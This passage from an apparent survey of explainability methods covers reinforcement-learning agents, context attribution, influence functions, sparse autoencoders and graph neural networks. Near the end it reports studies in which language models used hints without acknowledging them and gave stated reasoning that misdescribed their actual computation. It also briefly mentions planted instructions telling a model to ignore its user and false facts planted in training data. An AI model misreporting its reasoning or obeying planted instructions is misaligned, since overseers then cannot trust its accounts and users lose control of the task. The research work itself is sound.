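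A very simple agent shows why the targets need separating. A flag points left or right with equal chance. The agent goes where the flag points and always earns 1, and it would earn nothing by going the other way. The flag is the only feature, so its Shapley value is the difference between having it and not having it. When the flag points left, the results are:

| Target | With the flag | Without the flag | Score of the flag |
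|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of going left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Return | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value estimate | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that cannot see the flag goes the right way half the time, so its expected return is 0.5. The value estimate is 1 whichever way the flag points, so hiding the flag doesn't change it. The flag's score of 0 is correct for its effect on the value estimate, but it doesn't mean that the agent can do without the flag.

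Beechey and colleagues found the same contrast in Tic-Tac-Toe. Their agent played perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ended in a draw and every state had a value of 0. In one position, the agent had to block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks in that line got the highest outcome scores, but the prediction score was 0 for all nine squares.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function. According to Beechey and colleagues, this explains only the function's prediction, and readers may mistake it for an explanation of behaviour. Other studies applied SHAP to the chosen action, coded as a number. If 0 means left, 1 straight on and 2 right, the average of left and right is "straight on", which the agent might never choose. SVERL avoids this by averaging action probabilities.

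### When two features carry the same information

In another of their examples, a car passes two junctions on the way to its destination. The sign at the first shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows an arrow to the left and 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each action costs 1 and arriving earns 10. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode. The arrow and the distance get equal scores throughout:

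| Junction | Behaviour, each feature | Outcome, each feature | Prediction, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns, but the return is 8 either way. At the second, the correct turn returns 9 and the wrong one −1. A car that turned at random there would average 4, which is 5 less than the return from the correct turn, and the two features share that difference. The predicted returns at the two junctions are 8 and 9, which average 8.5, so the features lower the estimate at the first junction and raise it at the second.

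The distance gets half the credit for the turns even though the car ignores it, because either feature is enough to identify the junction. With marginal removal, the arrow would score 0.5 for behaviour and the distance 0. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal because marginal removal queries the policy in states that can't occur, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. They also doubt that a trained neural network often ignores a feature completely.

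### Tests on small games

Beechey and colleagues also used SVERL on a small version of Mastermind, in which the agent has three chances to guess a code of two letters, each A or B, and loses a point for each wrong guess. The code was AB, and the agent first guessed AA. The clue was that one letter was correct and in the right place, which left AB and BA as the possible codes. This clue got a positive score for both behaviour and outcome because it narrowed the choice. It got a negative score for prediction because the agent could still expect to lose half a point on average. If no letter had been correct, only BB would have remained and the agent could have expected to lose no more points.

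Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with two mines has about 175,000 states and 16 features, which is near the limit for calculating Shapley values exactly. One opened square was enough to locate the second mine, and it got the highest scores for behaviour and outcome. Some unopened squares that hid mines got negative outcome scores, perhaps because the agent was more likely to open a square it could see was unopened. Beechey and colleagues found support for this explanation when they calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening that square. They warn that the outcome scores alone couldn't have established it, because Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms. In an earlier paper, they accidentally swapped the scores for a taxi's two coordinates and interpreted the swapped scores.

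In one dice game, the agent can re-roll either or both of two dice, and it wins if the total is at least 10 when the game ends. In every state, a die had a negative prediction score exactly when the best policy was to re-roll it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that such scores could help an agent choose its actions. This may not work in general, because the flag in the earlier example has a prediction score of 0 but determines the correct action.

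Averaging these scores to describe the whole policy doesn't work either. The flag contributes 0.5 to the probability of going left when it points left and −0.5 when it points right, so its average contribution is 0. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour and prediction scores always average 0 over the states the agent visits. Outcome scores can have a nonzero average, and the flag's is 0.5.

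### The cost of the calculation

An exact explanation requires an average over the states for every subset of the features, so with n features, the number of terms grows as 2^n times the number of states. For the Minesweeper board, that is about 11 billion terms. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the results instead.

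One network learns the averages by training to predict the action probability with a random subset of the features hidden. In the flag example, the network's input is the same whenever the flag is hidden, but the correct probability of going left is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the others. The network minimises its squared error by outputting 0.5, which is the average that SVERL needs. A second network learns to output the Shapley values directly, using the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP. Outcome explanations need another network to estimate returns. To train it, the analyst must either run the agent with features hidden in one state at a time or reuse old experience, which may not contain the necessary actions.

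In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, all these networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which is large for a score of 0.25. In versions with 24 to 36 features, the first network took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates to train and the second took 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. These figures show only when the training loss stopped improving, because nobody can compute the exact scores for games of this size. In a separate experiment with a fixed target for the loss, the number of updates rose with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features.

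Beechey and Şimşek illustrate the method with one position from the largest game, in which the code has four letters chosen from A, B and C. After four guesses, the agent correctly chose CCCB. The clues for guesses two to four leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the clue for the first guess, AACA, rules out CCBC, because it showed one correct letter in the right place. Yet the scores credited guesses two to four and gave the first guess almost no influence, which Beechey and Şimşek considered sensible because they took that guess to be redundant. The low score could mean that the estimate is wrong, that the policy doesn't use the first clue, or that the agent's later guesses already reflect it.

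A variant of the method skips the first network and uses one randomly drawn state in place of each average. It halved the training time in the small game and was about as accurate as training with exact averages. Beechey and Şimşek have not tested whether any of these explanations help users.

### Copying a policy into a readable form

Many other methods exist only for agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and classifies them by what they explain and how. A method can explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Sequences have received the least attention, with 13 papers. In contrast, 88 papers make the policy itself readable, either by training a readable policy from the start (54 papers) or by fitting a surrogate to an opaque one (34 papers).

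Decision trees are the most common surrogates, with 17 papers. One of them, by Bastani and colleagues (2018), introduced VIPER. VIPER lets the tree act, records the action the original agent would have taken in each state the tree reached, and retrains the tree on the growing dataset. The tree therefore learns how to continue after its own mistakes, which it couldn't learn from recordings of the agent alone. VIPER also uses the agent's Q-value estimates to give more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward.

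A decision tree is readable only if its splits use features that people understand. Splits on the brightness of single pixels, for example, would not help anyone understand a video-game agent. Saulières describes a method that first converts the image into a list of game characters and their positions, so that the tree can split on an opponent's position. Other methods copy the policy into a short program, a set of rules or a graph that groups similar states.

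### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition explains an action by the rewards the agent expects from it. The designer divides the reward into meaningful parts, and the agent learns a separate estimate of q for each. Suppose a self-driving car slows down near a school, and its estimates are:

| Part of the reward | Slow down | Keep the same speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −1 | −7 | +6 |
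| Delay | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Comfort | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | −7 | −11 | +4 |

The last column is called a reward difference explanation. A shorter version gives only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, the lower collision risk is enough, because 6 is greater than 3. Unlike a feature attribution, this explanation refers to the future, but it explains a prediction in SVERL's sense. If the car's estimate of the collision risk is wrong, the table still shows correctly why the car slowed down, but it isn't a reliable guide to the danger.

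### Summaries of episodes

A policy summary shows what an agent does in important situations, so that people don't have to watch it for hours. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, Saulières's main example, selects short clips around important states. A state is important if the best action there has a much higher q than the worst. For the car with the road signs, this difference is 0 at the first junction and 10 at the second, so HIGHLIGHTS would select the second. A variant introduced alongside it, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also chooses clips that differ from each other.

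The clips show what the agent does at these moments but not why. Which clips are chosen also depends on the agent's estimates, so if it wrongly estimates that all its actions in a dangerous state are equally good, the summary will probably leave that state out.

### Counterfactual states and saliency maps

A counterfactual state is similar to the current one but leads the agent to choose a different action. In the flag example, it is the state with the flag pointing the other way. Finding one is harder when the state is an image, and researchers usually train a generative network to draw it. Saulières compares two such methods on the game Ms. Pac-Man, for an agent that moved right. The first produced an image in which the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from it. The second method's image showed her, partly visible, in a safe area on the left. Another method avoids impossible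 images by looking for a counterfactual state that the agent could reach from the current one.

Saliency maps, the subject of 32 papers in the survey, colour the parts of an image that influence the agent's choice. One common method blurs a small patch, measures how much the policy's output changes and repeats this across the image. Measuring changes in the value function's output can produce a second map, which may highlight different parts of the image. Other methods use gradients or the network's attention mechanism, a component that weights parts of the image.

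Viewers easily invent explanations for saliency maps. If a map highlights the score display, someone may conclude that the agent plays differently when it is ahead. An analyst can test this by changing only the displayed score and checking whether the agent's actions change. Saulières cites Atrey and colleagues (2020), who used such interventions on Atari games and concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

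Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly in the field, only 55 compare the quality of their method's explanations with that of another method for explaining agents.

### Reading plans inside the network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. Some agents play it well without a built-in model of the game's rules, and they play better when given extra time to compute before moving. This suggests that they plan ahead, but many learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

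Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in such an agent's activations, the numbers its network computes while it runs. The agent played on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The researchers trained linear probes, a simple kind of classifier, to predict from the activations at each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, which indicates that the network had computed the future pushes.

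The decoded pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. In one example, the agent began with a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. The agent extended several paths at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans inside the network and could steer the agent to carry out different ones. This is stronger evidence of planning than the agent's performance, because it shows that the plans affect the agent's actions.

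In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. They found that certain memory channels each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means the agent will push a box from there in that direction. The network's weights extend these paths step by step. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

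### Which methods treat the agent as a black box

Saulières calls a method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box and works from its observed behaviour or a surrogate. The label is not always a good guide to the access a method needs. The survey's group of model-agnostic explanations for actions includes five papers that used DeepSHAP, which works only on neural networks. The methods in this section need the following:

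| Method | What the analyst needs | Black box? |
|---|---|---|
| SVERL, behaviour | Queries to the policy and a record of visited states | Yes |
| SVERL, prediction | Queries to the value estimate and a record of visited states | Yes, if the agent or an observer supplies the estimate |
| SVERL, outcome | Queries to the policy, and the environment or suitable recordings | Yes |
| Copying the policy into a tree | Queries to the policy and usually the environment, plus estimates of q for VIPER | Mostly |
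| Reward decomposition | Separate estimates of q for each part of the reward | Usually not |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Recorded episodes and estimates of q | Only if the agent outputs q |
| Saliency by blurring | Queries with altered images | Yes |
| Saliency by gradients or attention | The inside of the network | No |
| Probes for plans | Activations, and the ability to change them for the causal test | No |

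If the agent doesn't output q, an analyst with a simulator can estimate it by forcing an action, letting the agent continue as usual, and averaging the returns over many runs. The analyst can then use HIGHLIGHTS on a black-box agent, but each estimate takes many complete episodes instead of one query.

Agents with memory also break the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. The Sokoban agent carries information from one step to the next, so its action depends on earlier boards as well as the current one. An analyst who changes one square must decide whether to keep the agent's memory, reset it or replay the whole game with the change, and the three choices can give different explanations.

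## Generative models

A generative model produces text or images instead of a score or a class. Like the agents in the previous section, it works in steps, and each step affects the next. A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most image generators start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by a written prompt.

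A generative model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the answers are not numbers that an analyst can average or subtract. There are also more places to look for an explanation. The content of an answer may come from a document in the prompt or from the training data, and in both cases the network computes the answer. An analyst who can only query the model can test the influence of the prompt. Tracing an answer to the training data usually requires access to both the data and the weights, and examining the computation requires access to the weights.

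### Turning a text into a number

The usual solution is to take one response that the model has already given and measure how its probability changes when the prompt changes. If the response R consists of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, then

p(R | prompt) = p(r₁ | prompt) · p(r₂ | prompt, r₁) · p(r₃ | prompt, r₁, r₂) · …

When a generative model scores a fixed text, it does no random sampling, so the same query gives the same number each time. LIME and Shapley values then work as they do for a model that scores loan applications.

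The explanation is about this wording, however. A change to the prompt may make the sentence less likely and a paraphrase of it more likely. Fixing the text can also hide indirect influence. To explain one sentence of a response, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) holds all the earlier sentences fixed. If a document led the model to write the first sentence, and the first sentence led to the second, removing the document may barely change the probability of the second.

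Some commercial services return only text, without probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, an analyst can ask many times and estimate the probability from the share of each answer. This fails for longer answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so repeated queries will almost never produce it again. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) mentions the option of measuring how similar new responses are to the original, but the explanation then depends on the measure of similarity.

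### Removing sentences from the prompt

ContextCite applies the idea behind LIME to documents in a prompt. It splits the documents into sentences, deletes a random selection of them, and records the probability the model assigns to the original response. After repeating this, typically 32 to 256 times, it fits a linear surrogate that predicts the log-odds of the response based on which sentences were present. Like LIME, it uses Lasso for selection, here to pick out sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for an accurate surrogate.

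Suppose a prompt contains two passages, A and B, and the analyst tries all four combinations:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the response | Log-odds | Probability from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.899 |
| A only | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.803 |
| B only | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.101 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.049 |

Adding passage A raises the log-odds by 4.39 if passage B is present and by 4.33 if it is absent, so the linear effect of A is about 4.36. The effect of B is about 0.78. (Lasso would shrink both slightly.) A multiplies the odds by about 78, and B by about 2.2. The surrogate is almost exact because the two passages hardly interact on the log-odds scale.

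Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on responses from two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, to tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from Wikipedia. They checked how far the response's probability fell when they deleted the highest-scored sentences, and whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, similarity of meaning and attention, the mechanism by which a network weights earlier tokens. The attention-based scores came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also gave planted instructions, such as a line in a web page telling the model to ignore its user, the highest score in more than 95 percent of cases.

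A high ContextCite score means that a sentence caused the response, whether or not it supports what the response says. If the model misreads a passage and states something false, ContextCite should point to that passage, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. ContextCite is therefore useful for finding errors, but its output is not a reliable list of citations.

If no sentence has much effect, the model probably answered from what it learned in training, but it is difficult to decide how small the effect must be. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a method that removes one passage at a time and records the fall in the log-probability of the response. In the example, the fall is 2.20 for A and 0.12 for B, or 95 and 5 percent of the total. The proposed rule attributes a passage's content to the prompt if the passage's share is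 at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages, and otherwise to the model's own knowledge. B's share is below one half, so the rule attributes its content to the model's own knowledge, even though the model gives this response only 5 percent of the time without the passages. The rule also attributes at least one passage's content to the prompt whenever any removal lowers the probability, even negligibly, because the largest share can't be below 1/k.

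### Repeated passages and interactions

Prompts often contain the same fact twice, for example when a search returns two reports of one event. Suppose a prompt contains passage A and an exact copy of it, and the response has a probability of 0.8 when at least one of them is present and 0.05 when neither is. Removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.8, so both score 0. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies such redundancy as a structural weakness of methods that score each part of the prompt separately.

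The linear surrogate does better, since it gives each copy an effect of 2.17. But it predicts a probability of 0.92 with both copies and 0.58 with one, when the real value is 0.8 in each case. More queries wouldn't fix this, because no sum of separate effects can describe two passages that can substitute for each other. Better estimates of one-at-a-time removal don't help either, for the same reason. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates all such effects to within a chosen error ε, and the number of queries it needs depends on ε, not on the number of passages. This is valuable for long prompts, but the two copies of A would still correctly score close to 0.

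SPEX looks for groups of words or passages that matter together. It represents the output f(S), where S is the set of parts that remain in the prompt, as a sum with one term for each group T:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T).

The sign of each term depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of the group's members. For the two copies of A, F is 0.30 for the empty group, −1.08 for each copy, and −1.08 for the pair. These four values reproduce all four log-odds exactly, and the term for the pair corrects the linear surrogate's error.

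A prompt with n parts has 2^n possible groups of parts, so SPEX relies on nearly all the terms being close to zero. It chooses which parts to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged data transmissions. Each important group then produces its own pattern of sign changes in the outputs, which SPEX can decode to identify the group without testing every candidate. This works for prompts of up to about 1,000 parts, but even 100 parts take about 20,000 queries.

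In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds that the two words matter as a pair. On a question that required combining facts from 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX ranked most important matched the three sentences human annotators had marked.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on GPT-4o mini, whose weights are secret. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly chose "false" 92.1 percent of the time. The group of words that contributed most to the error contained both uses of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. The result fits that explanation but shows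 only which words mattered. Testing the explanation would take more variants of the puzzle.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotators, because the annotators marked a flat set of items rather than the logical combinations that SPEX returns.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on randomly masked prompts and reads the important groups from the trees. Its surrogates were on average 15 to 25 percent more faithful than linear ones. The trees do worse when a group matters and its subgroups don't, and any group they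 report is only as reliable as their imitation of the model. Both papers acknowledge that people find groups harder to read than a list of scores.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

If nothing in the prompt explains an answer, the next place to look is the training data. The ideal test would remove one training example, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document. Influence functions estimate the change from the finished model. For a training example z and an answer z′, the influence is

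I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Two examples influence each other strongly if they push the weights in related directions, after allowing for how easily the weights move in each direction.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the number it predicts for every input, and is trained by least squares on the values 2, 4 and 9. It predicts their average, 5. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for the value 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1. Removing the 9, one of three examples, should therefore change the prediction by about −4/3. Retraining without it lowers the average to 3, a change of −2. The estimate is too small because the formula describes a tiny reduction in the example's weight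 in the loss, not its complete removal. Dividing by 1 − 1/3, which corrects for the example's effect on its own prediction, gives exactly −2.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is a faster method derived from the corrected formula, though it leaves out the correction because it made little difference to the results. It treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values and compresses the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix. Park and colleagues tested it by retraining on random subsets of the training set and correlating the predicted outputs with the real ones. On an image classifier and a small language classifier, TRAK was about as accurate as methods that train thousands of models, and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

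*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) later proved that TRAK's linear approximation and compression can both introduce large errors, so its ranking of training examples can differ greatly from the true one. TRAK still separates examples with a very large influence from those with a small one. The paper's main theorems assume fewer weights than training examples and a well-behaved loss.

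In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested TRAK and EK-FAC, another approximation, on Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions. When they removed a random 1 percent of the fine-tuning data, neither method predicted the change in the model's loss better than chance. This is compatible with Tong and colleagues' positive result, because the effect of a random removal depends on many small influences rather than a few large ones.

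MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.97 on the same task. It computes the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training, with the order of the data and the starting weights fixed. This takes three to five times as much computation as the original training for every answer the analyst wants to explain. The method needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and its accuracy falls as more of the data is removed. The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, but models learn facts mostly during pretraining, the much longer first stage.

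Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, examined pretraining directly. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, trained one small language model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained it, and kept only test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence contained the pattern or fact. For their largest models, the best results from three approximations were:

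| What the test case depended on | Top ten sentences that contained it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | Up to 86 percent |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51 percent |
| Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" | Up to 30 percent |
| Facts, general training text | Up to 35 percent |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26 percent |

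For reflexive pronouns, a keyword search that doesn't use the model found relevant sentences 100 percent of the time. For facts about two entities, such as Paris and France, 66 percent of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two.

A sentence can influence an answer without stating the fact, so these percentages aren't accuracy rates. For example, a model may learn from many sentences about Paris that "Paris" is a likely answer to questions about cities. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other grammatical sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself", were indirectly relevant. They used one random seed and models far smaller than commercial ones.

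A more direct check is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with false facts planted in the training data, such as replacing Italy with Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples per entity made the retrained model repeat the falsehoods less often than removing examples chosen by simpler baselines did. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of real changes to a language model's data. Current methods are therefore best used to find examples for someone to check, such as ones that may be mislabelled or planted. They aren't accurate enough to divide payment among the owners of training texts.

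None of this is possible with queries alone. A user can ask a commercial chatbot for its sources, but the chatbot generates that reply as it does any other.

### Reading the network's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token. A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things, so people can't read the list directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it in terms of a much larger set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. For an activation vector x, it computes

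z = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

and training minimises the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the total size of z. The penalty forces most latents to zero, and the hope is that those remaining each stand for something a person can name.

Researchers at Anthropic trained such autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). One latent was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the latent affects the output, which they could not have learned from a list of inputs that activate it.

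The main objection is that the latents may reflect the autoencoder as much as the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders from different random seeds on the same activations of Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30 percent of the latents matched. This resembles the problem with correlated features, where equally accurate models gave different explanations. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activations incompletely, so the network may rely on something that no latent represents.

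*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, published by Anthropic in 2025) follows the computation from one latent to another. It replaces part of each layer with a component made of sparse latents and trained to reproduce that part's output. For a single prompt, it holds the model's attention fixed and adds back the replacement's errors, so that the result matches the original model exactly. It then calculates how much each latent contributes to later ones and draws the largest contributions as a graph.

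"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its graph of the model's computation, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step. But the paper reports that its graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is the main question for some answers.

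*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) makes a more general claim about internal representations. In psychology, a global workspace is a small store of information that many specialised processes can use, and the title claims that the representations a model can put into words play this role. If so, changing one of them should affect many tasks as well as what the model reports. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, every layer adds to a shared vector that all later layers read, so evidence for a workspace has to show more than this built-in sharing.

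The most common internal explanation of an image generator is an attention map. At each step, the network weights the words of the prompt separately for each region of the image. Tang and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, added up these weights over all steps and layers of Stable Diffusion to get one heatmap per word. The maps for nouns overlapped well with the objects in the pictures, but those for adjectives often spread far beyond the object described.

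An attention map shows which regions of the image drew on a word, but the word may have had little effect on those regions. ContextCite reports uneven results for attention in language models, which is another reason for caution. A better test is to change the word and generate the image again from the same starting noise. This test needs only queries if the service lets the user fix the noise.

### The model's account of its own reasoning

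Language models can also explain their answers in words. Many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is easy to read and requires no special access to the model, but Kang and colleagues point out that such an explanation is itself a model output and can be wrong like any other.

In one example from circuit tracing, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of latents estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. The explanation was plausible and the method gives the right answer, but the network hadn't used it.

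Analysts without access to a model's weights can test its stated reasoning by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when A was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 by adding hints to questions (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

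Another kind of test changes the model's written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often removing one step changed the answer (necessity) and how often one step alone was enough to recover it (sufficiency). If a model follows its written reasoning, necessity should be high and sufficiency low. Of the 16 models tested, the general-purpose ones had a necessity below 18 percent, so their answers rarely depended on any one step. OpenAI's o4-mini, trained by reinforcement learning to reason, had a necessity of 74 to 88 percent and a sufficiency of at most 2 percent on five of six tasks. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, its necessity was 24 percent.

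However, written reasoning with low necessity may still reflect how the model reached its answer. If two steps contain the same information, removing either one changes nothing, as with the two copies of passage A. Some of the tasks were also easy. A model that can immediately classify a film review as positive or negative doesn't need its written steps, even if they accurately describe the features it used.

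Researchers still disagree about what follows from these results. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the real reasoning happens in the activations. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning and its final answer can differ in what they acknowledge. But researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. Using a hint that gives away the answer requires no such steps, so a model that fails to mention one may still write down a long calculation it depends on. The results also depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint, since automatic classifiers can give different rates for the same responses.

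A user with only query access can apply the removal test to a particular answer. If deleting a document from the prompt changes the answer but the stated reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Finding no omission is less conclusive, because the user can test only the causes they think of.

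## Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers. Graph neural networks (GNNs) make predictions from both the edges and the features of each node.

Each node in a GNN has a list of numbers, its representation, which starts out as the node's features. Most GNNs update these representations by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes this as three steps repeated in every layer. First, the network computes a message along each edge from the representations of the two nodes it connects. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours, for example by adding them up. Finally, an update function combines the result with the node's own representation.

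The toy model can serve as a single layer. Each node has one feature, x, which is 0 or 1, and sends it as a message to its neighbours. The layer updates a node's value to 3·x + 2·x·M, where M is the sum of the messages the node receives. If an account A has one neighbour, B, and both have x = 1, A gets the value 5. Deleting the edge between them lowers A's value to 3, although no feature has changed.

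With a second layer, a node's value also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. Suppose B has another neighbour, C, also with x = 1. After one layer, A has the value 5 and B, with its two neighbours, has 7. The second layer gives A 3·5 + 2·5·7 = 85. Without the edge between B and C, A would get 65. So A's prediction depends on an edge that doesn't touch A. Ying and colleagues call everything that can affect a node's prediction its computation graph.

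In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node, such as whether an account is fraudulent. In graph classification, it pools the final representations of all the nodes and predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. Some networks predict a label for an edge, or whether an edge exists.

### Why a feature table does not fit

Permutation importance and partial dependence work on the columns of a table. A table of A's own features would leave out the edge that contributed 2 of its 5 points. An analyst could add a yes-or-no column for every possible edge, but a molecule of 20 atoms would have 190 columns and one of 35 atoms would have 595. Atom numbering is also arbitrary, so "the edge between atoms 3 and 7" means something different in each molecule, and shuffling that column across a dataset would measure nothing useful. Most graph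 explainers therefore explain one prediction at a time and return part of the input graph.

Removing part of a graph is also harder than replacing a value, because deleting a node deletes its edges too. Deleting one carbon atom from a ring, for example, breaks the ring and may leave a structure that no chemist could make. The network still returns a prediction for that structure, as other models do for off-distribution inputs.

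Edges also interact strongly. Ying and colleagues describe an edge that matters only because another path completes a cycle with it, so no sum of separate edge scores can describe the effect. They also argue that gradients are a poor guide to edges that are either present or absent, because the gradient can be very large over only a very small interval.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph G_S and a small set of node features X_S that preserve as much information as possible about the prediction Y. Ying and colleagues measure this by mutual information:

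MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, it is 1 bit if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. H(Y) is fixed for a trained network, so maximising the mutual information means finding the subgraph for which the network's prediction is least uncertain.

Taken literally, this objective rewards certainty about any class. A subgraph that lowered the probability of the predicted class from 0.9 to 0.05 would give an entropy of 0.29 bits, so it would count as a better explanation than one that kept the probability at 0.9. In practice, Ying and colleagues avoid this by maximising the probability of the predicted class.

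A molecule with 35 bonds has about 34 billion possible sets of bonds, too many to test. GNNExplainer therefore lets each edge have a weight between 0 and 1, called a soft mask, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(predicted class | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + penalties.

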